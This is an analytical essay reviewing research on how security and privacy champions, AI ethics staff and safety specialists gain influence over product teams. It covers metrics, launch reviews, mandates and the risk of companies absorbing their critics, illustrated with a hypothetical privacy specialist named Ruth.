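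Weir and colleagues write that their result explains 69% of the variation between companies. This seems to be a mistake, because 0.69 appears to be the correlation, and the share of variation explained is its square, about 48%. Central staff alone explain about 31%, so champions seem to add information. But large companies tend to have more of everything, and the number of developers alone explains about 24%. The number of developers per specialist correlated only weakly with the activities (0.25). That ratio would probably matter more if champions worked mainly by being close at hand.

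In Black Duck's 2023 report, the 80 firms with champions scored 25% higher on average than the 50 without. Champion programs were also more common in the highest-scoring fifth of firms than in the lowest-scoring fifth, but the report gives conflicting figures. The shares are more than 80% and 20% in the text, but 88% and 38% in a highlighted box. Information Security Buzz, a trade site, reports 90% and 32% for the next edition.

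Champion programs are common among these firms but have not spread steadily. According to Weir and colleagues, the share of firms that got credit for creating or enlarging a champion group fell from 51% in 2012 to 42% in 2020. One possible reason they mention is that some firms had so many volunteers that the central team no longer had to select anyone. The scorecard in Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)* datasheet shows a share of 55%, or 67 of 121 firms, in the fifteenth edition.

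The newest edition covers 111 organizations. Black Duck (2026) reported in its announcement that short lessons given when needed are replacing multi-day courses, and that 29% more organizations now give security advice through open collaboration channels. These changes could make champions easier to train, or let developers get answers without asking their champion.

### Why mature firms might have champions anyway

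A higher score does not show that champions made a firm better at security, partly because the score counts the champion program itself. Creating a champion group, training champions, and finding new ones by observation are all activities on the list. If a firm without champions scores 36, a 25% advantage would put a firm with champions at 45, and up to three of those nine extra points could come from these activities.

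Older security programs are also more likely to have champions, and they score higher in general. This alone can make firms with champions score higher than those without. Suppose that 50 firms have old programs and score 50, another 50 have new programs and score 30, and champions have no effect on scores. If 40 of the old programs and 10 of the new ones have champions, firms with champions will average 46 and those without will average 34, a 35% difference that comes entirely from the age of the programs.

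Black Duck says it doesn't have enough data to tell which is the cause and which is the effect. Money and leadership could also explain the pattern, since an executive who cares about security may pay for champions, better tools and a larger central team in the same year.

Repeat assessments of the same firms provide limited evidence. Of the 49 firms in the 2023 data with at least two assessments, 13 got credit for creating or enlarging a champion group in the first assessment and 37 in the second, almost three years later on average. Scores rose in 44 of the 49. But these firms also added many other activities in the same period, so the totals can't show what the champions contributed. Comparing the firms that added champions with similar firms that did not would be more useful.

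Even a perfect comparison of BSIMM scores wouldn't show how secure the product is. As Weir and colleagues explain, the list of activities includes none that is simply "fix bugs". *Infiltrating Security into Development*, a companion paper by Weir, Migues and colleagues, describes a study by Kwon and Johnson of 2,386 healthcare organizations. Those that invested in security before an incident had fewer failures, and went longer before the next breach, than those that invested in response to one. This gives some reason to think that the kind of preventive work BSIMM counts is worthwhile. But the study didn't look at champions, so it doesn't show that firms need them to do that work.

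### Counting defects instead

Ruth's company could test champions in the same way as demonstrations, by giving champions to 25 randomly chosen teams in January and to its other 25 a year later. During that year, it would compare how many defects from each group's products reach users and how long the teams take to repair them.

Good champions find defects that would otherwise go unrecorded, so a team's own defect count can be misleading. Suppose a team makes 20 privacy mistakes a year. Without a champion, it finds 10 before release and users encounter the other 10. With a champion, it finds 15 and users encounter only five. A manager who saw only the team's records might conclude that the champion had made things worse, because recorded defects rose by half. To avoid this, the company could have outside testers examine released products from teams with and without champions, without telling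 the testers which teams had them.

Average repair times can also be misleading. If champions fix many small defects quickly, the average will fall even if serious defects wait as long as before, so the company should compare defects of similar severity. It should also count the champions' hours, because their protected time may delay other work. The program may still be worthwhile if it does, but the company can't judge that from defects alone.

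### Champions for responsible AI

Some companies, including Microsoft, have extended the idea to responsible AI. Research on security and privacy champions suggests this may be harder, because the problems are less clearly defined. Five of the 12 people whom Tahaei and colleagues interviewed considered security a more mature and widely accepted field than privacy, with clearer terms and measures. One had automated tools that could stop a developer from adding code with a serious security vulnerability, and another wanted more automation like this for privacy. A responsible AI champion who thinks a product treats a group of users unfairly may first have to explain what "unfairly" means.

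Choosing the right champions may also be harder for responsible AI than for security. A keen programmer can learn to spot common security flaws, but technical skill is less help in imagining how a product could hurt someone with a different life. One interviewee said men on her team sometimes asked why a phone number needed more protection, and women answered that sharing it gets them harassed. Another wanted a user advocate with "a little bit more of that social scientist in them". A company that recruits responsible AI champions only from its best engineers may miss people who can foresee these harms.

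Still, a local champion might make sure the question comes up among data scientists like those Nahar and colleagues observed, who saw no risks in their own projects. The champion might not persuade them, though. The few champions in the sticky-story experiment worked alone with a researcher, so the experiment can't show how they would have affected anyone else.

### How programs fail

A company may not pay champions for the work. One of the 12 privacy champions studied by Tahaei and colleagues, a software engineer, said, "It's not part of my job", and found that it did little for his career or pay. Enthusiasm can make up for this for a while, and most of the 12 did not do the work for rewards. But if a company relies on enthusiasm, champions will put the work aside at every deadline, because their managers still judge them on features. Tahaei and colleagues recommend promotions and fair pay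 for the extra work, and project schedules that allow for it.

Champions also leave, and the most committed may be the most willing to go. The same engineer had quit an earlier job because he disagreed with how a project treated privacy. Weir and colleagues found that many of the 70 companies assessed more than once had created or abandoned a whole champion group between assessments. If Omar leaves and nobody replaces him, the chat team may go on assuming that someone is looking after privacy.

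A company may also appoint champions without training them. In Black Duck's fifteenth edition, 67 firms got credit for creating or enlarging a champion group, but only 41 for developing champions through training and events, so at least 26 firms got credit for the group but not for the training. Some of them may have offered training that the assessors judged too limited to count. Even so, a champion with little training could easily reassure a team that ought to be worried.

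The hardest failure for central teams to see is a shift of responsibility onto people with little time and no authority. Weir and colleagues recommend part of this shift. They advise central teams to leave the technical side of software security to product teams and their champions, and to concentrate on company-wide matters such as standards and onboarding. Champions would then need more of the specialist skills, such as penetration testing (attacking a system to find weaknesses), and central staff would need more skill in negotiation and training.

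Relying on champions makes sense because product teams know their own code and a central team of six can't inspect the work of 800 developers. But it requires people who do security part-time to become the technical experts. Companies may also be tempted to cut their specialists. In 2023 Black Duck reported that shrinking budgets had led firms to reduce expensive work that depends on experts and is hard to automate. A finance director who learns that 200 champions equal 20 full-time staff may ask why the company still needs Ruth's team of five.

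Colleagues can shift responsibility in the same way. Equinor tells its champions that security is everyone's responsibility, but once a team has a champion, the other engineers have an easy excuse to leave privacy to that person. Ruth can reduce this risk by writing down what Omar does and doesn't have to do. He might ask the basic questions at each design review and report serious defects to her. The product manager would stay responsible for fixing them, and Ruth's team would judge the difficult cases. If Omar then misses a stored copy, nobody can reasonably say that protecting deleted messages was his job alone.

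## How do AI ethics staff influence product teams?

Ruth's company can divide up privacy work clearly because privacy staff have had years to work out what it involves. AI ethics staff often have fewer established practices to draw on. Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* had no formal process to rely on and got things done through personal connections and their choice of words. Many saw the routine checks in privacy and security as an example to follow.

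### Entrepreneurs without resources

Three of the four researchers were at Stanford and the fourth at Google. In 2022 they spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics, and drew up a list of 85 professionals with varied jobs, backgrounds and employers. They found more people through interviewees' referrals and LinkedIn's recommendations. Those who refused an interview cited non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers and worries about privacy. Four of the 25 who accepted would not let the researchers record them.

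Most of the 25 participants worked, or had worked, on responsible AI. Four worked in machine learning without that focus, and the researchers included them to learn how outsiders see ethics staff. All but one of the 25 had a graduate degree, and their companies had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. The study probably leaves out the people with the most to fear from their employer.

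Ali and colleagues call AI ethics staff "ethics entrepreneurs", after the sociological term "institutional entrepreneur". An institutional entrepreneur breaks with an organization's usual way of working and tries to establish a new one. This requires convincing others that the organization is failing at something and that a particular change would fix it. The original theory assumed that institutional entrepreneurs have enough resources to succeed, but ethics staff mostly don't, so they have to rely on colleagues for time, money and authority.

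### Finding the person a team listens to

Dave (all names are pseudonyms) worked in trust and safety, which deals with abuse of a company's products. Before presenting results to a team, he asked around to find out whose opinions mattered there. Then he met with the team's manager and an engineer who knew the team to decide who needed to attend. Other ethics staff cultivated supporters in middle management. This takes tact, because people tire of an advocate who asks for too much help. Ayesha, who had worked at several technology companies, said of engineers, "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much."

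In *RAI Advocacy* (2025), Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu describe similar methods. They interviewed 22 people who considered themselves advocates for responsible AI (RAI), 16 of them at the same large company as two of the researchers. Only eight had RAI in their job description. One advocate suggested finding out who usually tells a leader about customers, and getting that person to present customers' concerns about AI. Another showed executives a table with 50 rows, all of them red, in a format they already used to track progress. When the executives asked for improvement, the advocate could tell them how many people it would take and how long. A third had learned that supporters need material for meetings, such as a one-page summary or a few slides, before they can argue on an advocate's behalf.

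A reorganization can quickly undo much of this work. Technology companies reorganize their teams often, and some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed called this a major obstacle. James, a doctoral student, had three bosses during a three-month internship. He could not find out what earlier staff had tried, so he risked repeating it. He thought managers were experimenting with the company's structure the way they tested changes to its website.

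If a company reassigns an influential engineer whom an advocate has spent six months getting to know, the advocate has to start again with people who have no reason to trust her. A one-page summary may outlast the relationship, since whoever inherits the project can still read it, but she will still have to learn whose opinion the new team respects.

### Offering a better product

Kate, who had held AI ethics jobs at several companies, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers because she thought the words were loaded. She learned each team's jargon and told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product," a goal that, in her experience, everyone could support.

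Several advocates in Duran and colleagues' study did the same. One talked about good design from the user's point of view. Another dropped the official terms whenever people began arguing about them, and asked the team to imagine three things that could go wrong over the next year and ways to prevent them. A different approach was to show people they were already doing the work. When a product team decided not to run AI on confidential emails, an advocate pointed out that this counted as an RAI measure because it protected privacy.

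The word "ethics" can sound like an accusation, which is one reason to avoid it. Duran and colleagues cite research on the "moral mum effect", employees' reluctance to raise moral objections because it is hard to do so without implying that a colleague has behaved badly. Low-status employees are more reluctant. An advocate who talks about quality can describe the same fault without blaming anyone.

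Moral language may also make the speaker seem less expert. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) drew on 75 interviews with researchers, developers, open-source contributors and activists. Widder concluded that ethics work based on numbers and automation had gained some legitimacy, while work based on lived experience had not. This stigma against certain kinds of knowledge would explain why advocates choose their words so carefully.

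Careful wording does not always remove the stigma. Duran and colleagues interviewed one person who had grown up in East Africa and had found that personal stories sometimes won colleagues over. But early in their career, this person presented a responsible AI goal to an executive, using a business argument developed with their managers that customers cared about the issue and the company should too. The executive kept bringing the conversation back to race and took the presentation as a claim that the technology was racist.

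Avoiding the word "ethics" also has a long-term drawback. According to other research that Duran and colleagues cite, people who regularly raise ethical issues encourage others to do the same, especially if they are leaders. An advocate who talks only about quality may get a hearing now, but she does little to make it normal for others to raise ethics.

### When the metric points the other way

Offering a better product persuades a team only if the advocate and the team agree on what "better" means. Many companies define it with a North Star metric, a main measure of success such as revenue or monthly users. They give each team smaller metrics that contribute to it, and employees' careers depend on these numbers.

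Suppose Lena, an AI ethicist at Ruth's company, finds that the chat summaries are less accurate when people mix English and Hindi. These chats are 5% of the total. The team's metric is the share of all summaries that are accurate.

| | Other chats (95%) | Mixed-language chats (5%) | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 92% | 82% | 91.5% |
| After a fix with no side effects | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| After a fix that costs other chats one point | 91% | 91% | 91% |

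Either fix closes the gap completely. The first raises the team's metric by only half a point, which may not seem worth a month of work. The second lowers it, so by the company's definition Lena has made the product worse. She could argue that an average is the wrong measure, but then she would be disputing the metric as well as offering a better product.

Product teams often expected fairness work to make a model less accurate or hurt revenue. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues about having to reassure teams in advance that it would not. Dave often heard this worry but had not seen it come true. He may be right about the products he worked on, though nobody checked.

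Ethics staff also found it hard to produce metrics of their own. When one recommended a fairness toolkit, which shows how well a model works for different groups of people, engineers replied, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" They wanted a target, as they would for any other task, but often neither law nor research provided one. In Duran and colleagues' study, one advocate's boss wanted to know how much carbon a research proposal on sustainability would remove, which the advocate called "an impossible ask".

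James's internship shows how high the standard of proof can be. His company made its money from engagement, the time and attention users give a platform. His team had to find evidence of real-world harm strong enough to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by slowing it down. The same comparison stalled Ruth's business case. James saw no such evidence while he was there, so engagement stayed the priority. The company's data systems were also poorly suited to collecting that evidence.

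Someone once advised Dave that if a chief executive made ethics or fairness one of the North Star metrics, "that would have just changed everything". Such a metric would give engineers a reason to listen to ethics staff, but it would also reward them for improving whatever the company had chosen to count. Ali and colleagues worry that ethics staff already spend time trying to measure something that may not be measurable, when they could be putting useful practices in place.

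### Arriving before the deadline

Several interviewees had their best experiences when they joined a project at the idea stage, because their suggestions could still change its direction. More often, teams consulted them after training a model and shortly before releasing it. Gabriel, who worked on ethics at a large technology company, thought early contact would prevent most of the anger that late advice causes, and asked why teams came to ethics review "so late in the game".

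Ali and colleagues suggest that companies treat ethics and product development as separate activities with separate aims. Another, simpler explanation is time pressure. Leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and a team short of time has little reason to invite someone who may find more work for it to do. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a nonprofit, said teams were friendly but told her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

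Some product teams may not know that their company has AI ethics staff. The researchers wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms and asked about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. This is a tiny sample of acquaintances, but product managers who have never heard of the ethics staff will not call them in early, however well the staff get on with people they have met.

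Product teams also need a budget to act on early advice. They might have to collect a new dataset, relabel an old one, or give someone time to test a model for fairness. When the company set no money aside for this, ethics staff sometimes asked the product team to pay for it from its own project budget. Lena could ask at the idea stage for the training data to include chats in Hindi and English, but the same request three weeks before launch might mean missing the launch date.

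Because time was short, some ethics staff made automated tools as easy to use as possible, so that teams could run them without an ethicist. This can save hours and helps advocates who can't attend every meeting. But Nahar and colleagues found that non-champions often dismiss responsible AI (RAI) tools. Even an easy tool may find Lena's gap in five minutes and still leave the engineers asking for a threshold. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) criticizes design research more broadly for mostly offering practitioners tools, which do not address differences in power or the way business priorities shape technical discussions.

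An advocate in Duran and colleagues' study preferred to spend an afternoon writing a page of guidance for one team, because teams given general resources just came back with more questions. That page is probably more useful than a link to the company's website, but writing one takes an afternoon per team, which is hard to keep up across 50 teams.

### Why one team listens and another doesn't

These tactics depend on conditions that the advocate doesn't control. Lena might persuade a team that has a curious manager, a distant launch date and a metric that improves when the product works for more people. She could make the same arguments just as skilfully to a team with none of these and fail. Ali and colleagues heard about product teams that were "deeply curious and empathetic", but also about some that became defensive. Others acknowledged a criticism but said they would not act on it. Some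 tried to hand all the work to the ethics staff, who could not do it alone because they needed the product team's knowledge of the model.

Siva, a director at a large technology company, was one of the four interviewees without an ethics focus. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, and that small teams could not keep auditing every product. He also said he had never noticed an ethical problem near a launch, which he attributed to the company being "well-managed". Academics had publicly criticised the company, including his part of it, several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva may have been guarded with a researcher, but Dave's skill at reading a room would not help much with a director who sees no ethical problems to discuss.

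Ethics staff adapted by working closely with people who cared and sometimes giving up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. One of the advocates in Duran and colleagues' study had done the same after finding it draining to work with people who didn't care. This is sensible for someone with little time, but the teams most likely to overlook a harm may get the least help. It also makes the advocates' tactics look more effective than they are, because an advocate who mostly works with willing teams will remember a lot of successes.

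None of these studies measured how often advice led to a change. Ali and colleagues cite a related 2022 survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% had made recommendations that the audited organization did not carry out. An auditor needed only one such recommendation to be counted, so the figure doesn't show what share of recommendations organizations ignored.

### Who takes the risk

Ethics staff who have to rely on their own persistence to influence product teams also take the blame themselves. Sam said that loudly calling for a slower release was risky because no process required it, so she had to appeal to leaders herself. Engineers who delay a product to look into an ethical concern also take a risk, because their promotions depend on launches and metrics.

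Dave had started the AI ethics work at an earlier employer and left because of this pressure. He would have been the one to see any serious problem with a launch, and he expected that he would then have to act, in effect, as a whistleblower without protection. He pointed out that ethics staff may have to tell a team to cancel a release even though they are too junior to make such decisions.

Dave is a white man, and many interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that the colleagues most committed to the work often belonged to these groups, and that it "hits differently" for people who have experienced discrimination. She felt she had to speak up when something terrible was happening, and then had to answer hostile remarks gracefully. Several interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google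 in 2020 was widely reported, as evidence of the danger.

Ali and colleagues did not compare the careers of ethics staff with those of similar employees, so the study can't show how often speaking up harms a career. But an advocate who expects to suffer for speaking up will choose her issues cautiously, and the company will hear about fewer of them.

### Soft resistance

User-experience (UX) professionals, who study users and design what appears on the screen, have a similar problem. They are closer to the product than most ethics staff, but product managers can overrule them. Wong (2020), in *Values by Design Imaginaries*, borrowed the term "soft resistance" to describe how some of them try to change a company's priorities using its own language and methods, so that their efforts look like ordinary business. The resistance is "soft" because it challenges some of the company's habits while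 accepting others, such as the assumption that every improvement should pay for itself.

Wong interviewed 12 people and went to 12 meetups on technology and ethics between 2018 and 2020. *Using Design Fiction Memos to Analyze UX Professionals’ Values Work Practices* (Wong, 2021) also describes this project. One interviewee, Britney, worried that a piece of business software would make life miserable for the employees who had to use it all day. She doubted that this would move product managers, so she told them instead that the company risked bad publicity and losing its clients' trust, and "trust" was one of its official values.

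Laura, a researcher at an educational technology company, used the engineers' bug-tracking software to list harmful or missing features that the team had decided to postpone dealing with, so that she could raise each one again. Genevieve had to design a dashboard that showed managers how fast their staff were working. She and her colleagues explored whether it could also show that people who take breaks perform better.

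*Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work* (2021) sorts such tactics by three goals: making room for UX staff to work on values, making those values visible to colleagues, and changing how the organization handles them. Laura's list serves the second goal, and could serve the third if the team began treating its entries like other bugs. Wong does not report whether the team did.

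The tactics take patience, which may be why Britney's boss compared the UX staff to tugboats slowly turning a large ship. *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (2024) recommends combining the tactics into a strategy, and acknowledges that larger changes may have to come from higher up in the organization. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow for staff who learn of each problem only when someone brings it to them.

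One of Wong's cases suggests why advocates avoid forceful tactics. At a business software company, an accessibility team checked whether people with disabilities could use each product, and could block a release until engineers fixed the problems. Some designers called them the "accessibility police", and one complained about having to design for the "lowest common denominator". The company eventually took away the team's power to block releases. The team could still offer reviews, but product teams did not have to accept them, and the accessibility team could no longer comment on design.

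Wong attributes the loss partly to the accessibility team's failure to come across as helpful. Tone may have played a part, but colleagues might have resented even a friendly team for blocking releases and delaying their work. Either way, the team still needed their goodwill despite its formal authority.

### Does the company absorb its critics?

The most serious objection to all of these tactics is that advocates who speak the company's language end up pursuing its goals. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) bases this argument on fieldwork and interviews with 17 people, most of whom had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs. All worked or had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California.

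One employee with "ethics" in her job title at a business software company described her work as translation. She turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for rejecting customers, and looked for ways to reconcile revenue metrics such as clicks with real value for users. She also gave talks, ran workshops and criticised her own industry in public. Another employee, at a social media company, saw it as his job to counter the belief that product teams know best. When he met outside researchers, he spent much more time asking questions than pitching ideas.

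Companies created jobs for ethics leaders in response to outside criticism of how the industry makes money and judges success, but then expected them to work by the industry's usual methods. Metcalf and colleagues argue that three of the industry's beliefs could absorb ethics work. The first, "meritocracy", is the idea that a company will behave well if it hires the best people. "Technological solutionism" is the belief that the right tool or checklist can fix an ethical problem, and "market fundamentalism" is the belief that an ethical measure is worth taking only if it pays.

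Most of the tactics in this section rely on one of these beliefs. Advocates look for good people to work with, build tools that are easy to use, and promise a better product. One interviewee told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics "never makes you money" but "can save you a lot of money". Another recalled an internal negotiation about whether to accept a client, in which people talked about "mechanics and politics" and ethics never really came up.

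Ali and colleagues accept much of this but reply that some interventions succeed. Some staff persuade a team to test a model or change a design, which critics overlook when they dismiss corporate ethics as mere public relations. Results are inconsistent because they depend on individuals. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) agrees that AI ethics professionals are sometimes powerful enough to establish new practices that change products, but warns against relying on them without strong regulation.

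The reply answers the claim that ethics staff achieve nothing, but Metcalf and colleagues were more concerned with which changes ethics staff can achieve. If a company only allows changes that suit its business, advocates may succeed often without ever affecting the practices that cause the most harm. To tell whether a company has absorbed its advocates, one would have to look at cases where ethics and business clearly conflict.

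The studies contain a few such cases, and business interests prevailed in most of them. Several people told Ali and colleagues about a feature where the right solution was not to use AI, which is hard to present as an improvement to an AI product. Laura wanted to include more students from tribal colleges in her research, but a colleague in marketing told her there were too few of them to justify the expense. She considered studying rural students instead, because they were a larger group and would make a better business case. That might include some tribal students, but the company would no longer be studying their specific needs.

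A client asked a business software company for help with accessibility. Francine, an accessibility engineer there, and her colleagues believed the client was involved in harming migrant families at the US border, so she and a co-worker drafted a letter of protest. A senior executive told them, in effect, to do their jobs, and the company hired a contractor to help the client. Francine was relieved that she didn't have to do the work herself, but she had also wanted the company to acknowledge the problem, and it never did.

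A few cases can't settle the question, especially as people may remember defeats over principle better than quiet victories, but they do suggest how an advocate can check herself. Britney talked about reputation in order to help users, and she could still say what she wanted for them. If an advocate can no longer name a change she would support even though it would cost the company money, talking this way has probably changed her priorities more than the company's.

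### Generative AI and the frontier labs

Most of this evidence comes from an earlier period of AI. Duran and colleagues point out that the US political climate favoured responsible AI at the time of their interviews, and that advocacy may be different in companies eager to follow a change in politics. Their interviewees had already needed to adjust to generative AI. At one company, advocates from different teams had formed a community before the first generative features shipped. Nobody knew how the review process should apply to these features, so the advocates worked it out together and shared what they learned.

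The studies provide little evidence about the companies that build the most advanced models. The smallest employer in Ali and colleagues' study had about 6,000 staff, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic had in 2022. Some safety researchers at companies that build these models train or test the model itself, so they may be able to change its behaviour without first persuading a separate product team. The change can reach every product that uses the model. These researchers would still have to compete for computing power and for time before a release.

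Safety advocates may also find it harder to avoid moral language. Lena can truthfully tell engineers that a fairer summary is a better summary, but a researcher who fears that a model could help someone build a weapon can't make a similar argument, because the model may please every customer and still be dangerous.

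## How does goodwill become a rule or a launch decision?

Suppose Ruth persuades her product manager, and the chat summaries stop quoting deleted messages. Six months later the manager has moved to another product, and the replacement has never heard of Ruth. The team is now building a search feature that reads from the same stored copies. Ruth's earlier success gives her no claim on the new manager's time, so she has to start again.

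She could avoid this if the company turned its agreement into something that still applies after the people who agreed have left. The company might require a review, set aside a budget, put a metric in managers' goals, make an executive responsible, or adopt a release criterion (a test that a product has to pass before launch).

### What each arrangement adds

Ruth's company already has a launch review, but its reviewers only check that the team has filled in a form. If the review required someone from her team to question the engineers, that person could ask where the summaries get their text, and the chat team couldn't ship until it had answered. If Ruth has to rely on persuasion, she gets that answer only from teams willing to give it.

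With a budget, she would not have to borrow engineers who are busy with the crash. Other safety measures need far more resources than an advocate could collect by asking teams for spare capacity as a favour. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

A metric in managers' goals gives them a personal reason to care. One Nordic energy company added "impact awareness" to its data scientists' performance reviews, so they could get credit for taking part in fairness audits or pointing out an ethical trade-off. This example comes from MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, which draws on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and executives. A European telecommunications firm in the same article gives an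 award to teams that make hard ethical decisions, such as shelving a promising model because it was unfair.

An executive owner can settle a dispute that Ruth and the product manager can't. This arrangement is probably the least durable of the five, since executives leave too. A company can also name an owner for each project, as one financial services firm did. "If it's everyone's job, it's no one's job," its head of AI governance explained to MIT Sloan Management Review.

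Ruth's business case stalled when nobody could agree on the risk. If the company had a release criterion for deleted messages, the team would have to show that the feature met it before launching, even if people still disagreed about the risk.

### From wish list to routine

In 2020, few AI ethics staff could count on any of this. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners and sorts the practices they described into common, emerging and hoped-for. It was common for nobody to be accountable for the results, for incentives to be misaligned, and for companies to act only under outside pressure. Emerging practices included company-wide frameworks and metrics, and attempts to find problems before they did harm. The practitioners hoped that companies would count a product's effect on society as part of its results.

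The researchers also presented their early findings at a workshop during a large machine learning conference. The workshop's recommendations included giving people at several levels of an organization a veto. This is a useful record of what people in the field wanted, but attendees of such a workshop are likely to favour vetoes, and they didn't have to consider how a company would release anything if many employees had one.

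Three years later, some companies had made part of the list routine. *Minimum Viable Ethics*, by Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Jonathan Mayer, draws on interviews from February to July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics, or recently had, at eight technology companies. The companies had from about 300 to about 300,000 employees, and some had only just hired their first full-time ethics staff.

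The more established companies had added an ethics review to the privacy, security and accessibility reviews that every release went through. It had several stages, and named people had to approve each one. Product teams submitted risk assessments and test results, and some senior leaders asked whether the teams had cherry-picked their data. The reviewers could require essential changes before a release and schedule slower ones for later versions.

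Some of these reviews began as optional, and one interviewee remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. The reviews later became compulsory with leadership's support. By then, the ethics staff had learned what worked and product teams knew what to expect. This order seems sensible, because if Ruth had demanded a compulsory review in her first month, she would have had to design it before she knew how the teams worked.

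Ethics staff also made agreements with individual teams. They assigned each team a contact, wrote down how the two groups would work together, or set shared performance targets. In some companies they built fairness measures into the system that engineers use to compare two versions of a product on real users. Engineers then saw the fairness results next to the business results without an ethicist having to ask for them.

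A crisis can speed this up. Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams gave ethics staff unusual freedom during elections and public unrest, or after bad press. The freedom was temporary, but some of the changes lasted. For example, one engineer's method for distinguishing kinds of sensitive content during high-risk periods grew into a broader project. An advocate who has a proposal ready before a crisis therefore has a better chance of getting a permanent rule.

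Safety work has since become more formal, at least on paper. Deng and colleagues found dedicated jobs and standard procedures in studies from 2023 on. Laws have also begun to cover developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's safety practices align with California's law on frontier AI and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. But progress is uneven. A compliance officer told MIT Sloan Management Review that they had no structured training or audits, "just a checklist that engineers and compliance teams review."

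### How much a review changes

Ethics staff who had a place in the release process didn't always have much say over the product. One applied scientist joined a major launch three months before the release date and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Measurement rarely gets in a product team's way, but a fix may delay a launch or remove a feature. One interviewee said of a fairness metric, "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another." Another group of ethics staff wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests that people could misuse. The product team considered answering those requests an exciting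 feature to sell. It kept the feature but accepted the cautious advice about other parts of the system.

Product teams under time pressure also preferred quick patches. One company added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems. A patch like this can satisfy a reviewer without changing the underlying model.

The strongest support came from the law. One interviewee thought the best way forward was to let lawyers arbitrate, because if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." A product manager who worked on fairness said that when there is no legal risk and a fix would seriously hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today."

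Several ethics staff did not want the final decision. They saw their job as supplying accurate information and thought product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. This division of labour is reasonable if managers do weigh the information, but many interviewees admitted they had little insight into how product teams made decisions. Interviews with ethics staff could therefore only partly answer the study's question of how ethics work affects products.

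### Safety staff, risk managers and laboratory inspectors

Research on safety and risk specialists, whom companies have employed for much longer, offers some help. Three field studies examine how these specialists gained influence over people who did not report to them.

Thibault Daudigeos (2013), in *In Their Profession's Service*, studied occupational safety and health staff at a large construction company in depth. They had little formal authority over the managers who ran the work, and mostly gained influence unobtrusively. They adapted their arguments to the listener, drew on contacts inside and outside the company, and worked safety into the company's existing processes. Ruth could similarly add a question about stored copies to the template that engineers use for every new design. The engineers would then answer it as part of designing the feature, and nobody would have to agree to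 a new privacy procedure. Daudigeos studied influence, not accident rates, so his work is evidence of how specialists change procedures but not of whether those procedures protected anyone.

Tools can have a similar effect. *How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) followed risk managers at two large British banks over several years. Those at one bank became much more involved in important decisions than those at the other. The researchers traced influence to "toolmaking", in which specialists build their knowledge into reports, models and other tools that decision-makers use. It mattered whether other people could understand a tool and whether its makers still had to be there to interpret it.

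A specialist can get either of these wrong. If Ruth builds a risk model that only she can read, directors will ignore it. If she builds a dashboard that turns green when a team has filled in its form, directors may use it every week and never call her. A one-page report on what each product does with deleted data might work better, because a director can follow it but will want to ask her what the worst entry means. Many AI ethics staff instead aim to build tools that teams can run without them, which may leave them with less influence over what happens to the results.

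Two banks are too few to show that the tools caused the difference, since the banks also had different leaders and histories. But the comparison at least includes a less successful case, as Kellogg's study of two hospitals does.

Ruthanne Huising's *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015) is the most relevant study to rules. It uses long-term observation to compare two groups of safety specialists who oversaw research laboratories at a university. Both groups had formal authority to enforce safety rules but struggled to get researchers to accept it. One group handed off its menial work, which Huising calls "scut work", to lower-ranking staff, as rising professions often do. The other group kept doing this work in the laboratories, where its members learned how each one worked and got to know the people there. Researchers were more willing to do what these specialists asked.

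Huising's finding suggests that a right to enforce a rule and a reputation for being useful support each other. Ruth could offer to fill in the privacy form with each team, which is tedious work that a senior specialist might think beneath her. She would have to ask where the data comes from, and would probably find the stored copies. Some of the ethics staff in *Minimum Viable Ethics* did similar work when they tried to catalogue their companies' AI models, including what data each used and who owned it, which was difficult because the original developers had often left. They learned from the catalogue where to look for problems. It may also have earned them goodwill, but that is a guess.

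### The dispute over mandates

The main argument for mandates is that they reach unwilling teams. When cooperation was voluntary, the people who let ethics staff work on their products were often those with a personal interest in ethics and time to spare. The data scientists who ignored responsible AI templates in Nahar and colleagues' study would not have volunteered. A compulsory review is also more likely to survive a reorganization than an arrangement based on friendship, and it lets a junior employee attribute a delay to the requirement instead of presenting it as her own idea.

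Critics reply that people who are required to complete a step will do as little as they can. The privacy champions were also split over this problem, known as checkbox compliance. A data leader told MIT Sloan Management Review that the company's checklist was "more about reasonable compliance than meaningful change." In some companies, the team that built a model also assessed its fairness, and nobody checked the assessment.

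A mandate can also narrow what advocates work on. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said their teams had moved much of their effort to legal compliance, leaving little for other concerns, such as explaining AI decisions to users. One had worked on such explanations until the team changed direction.

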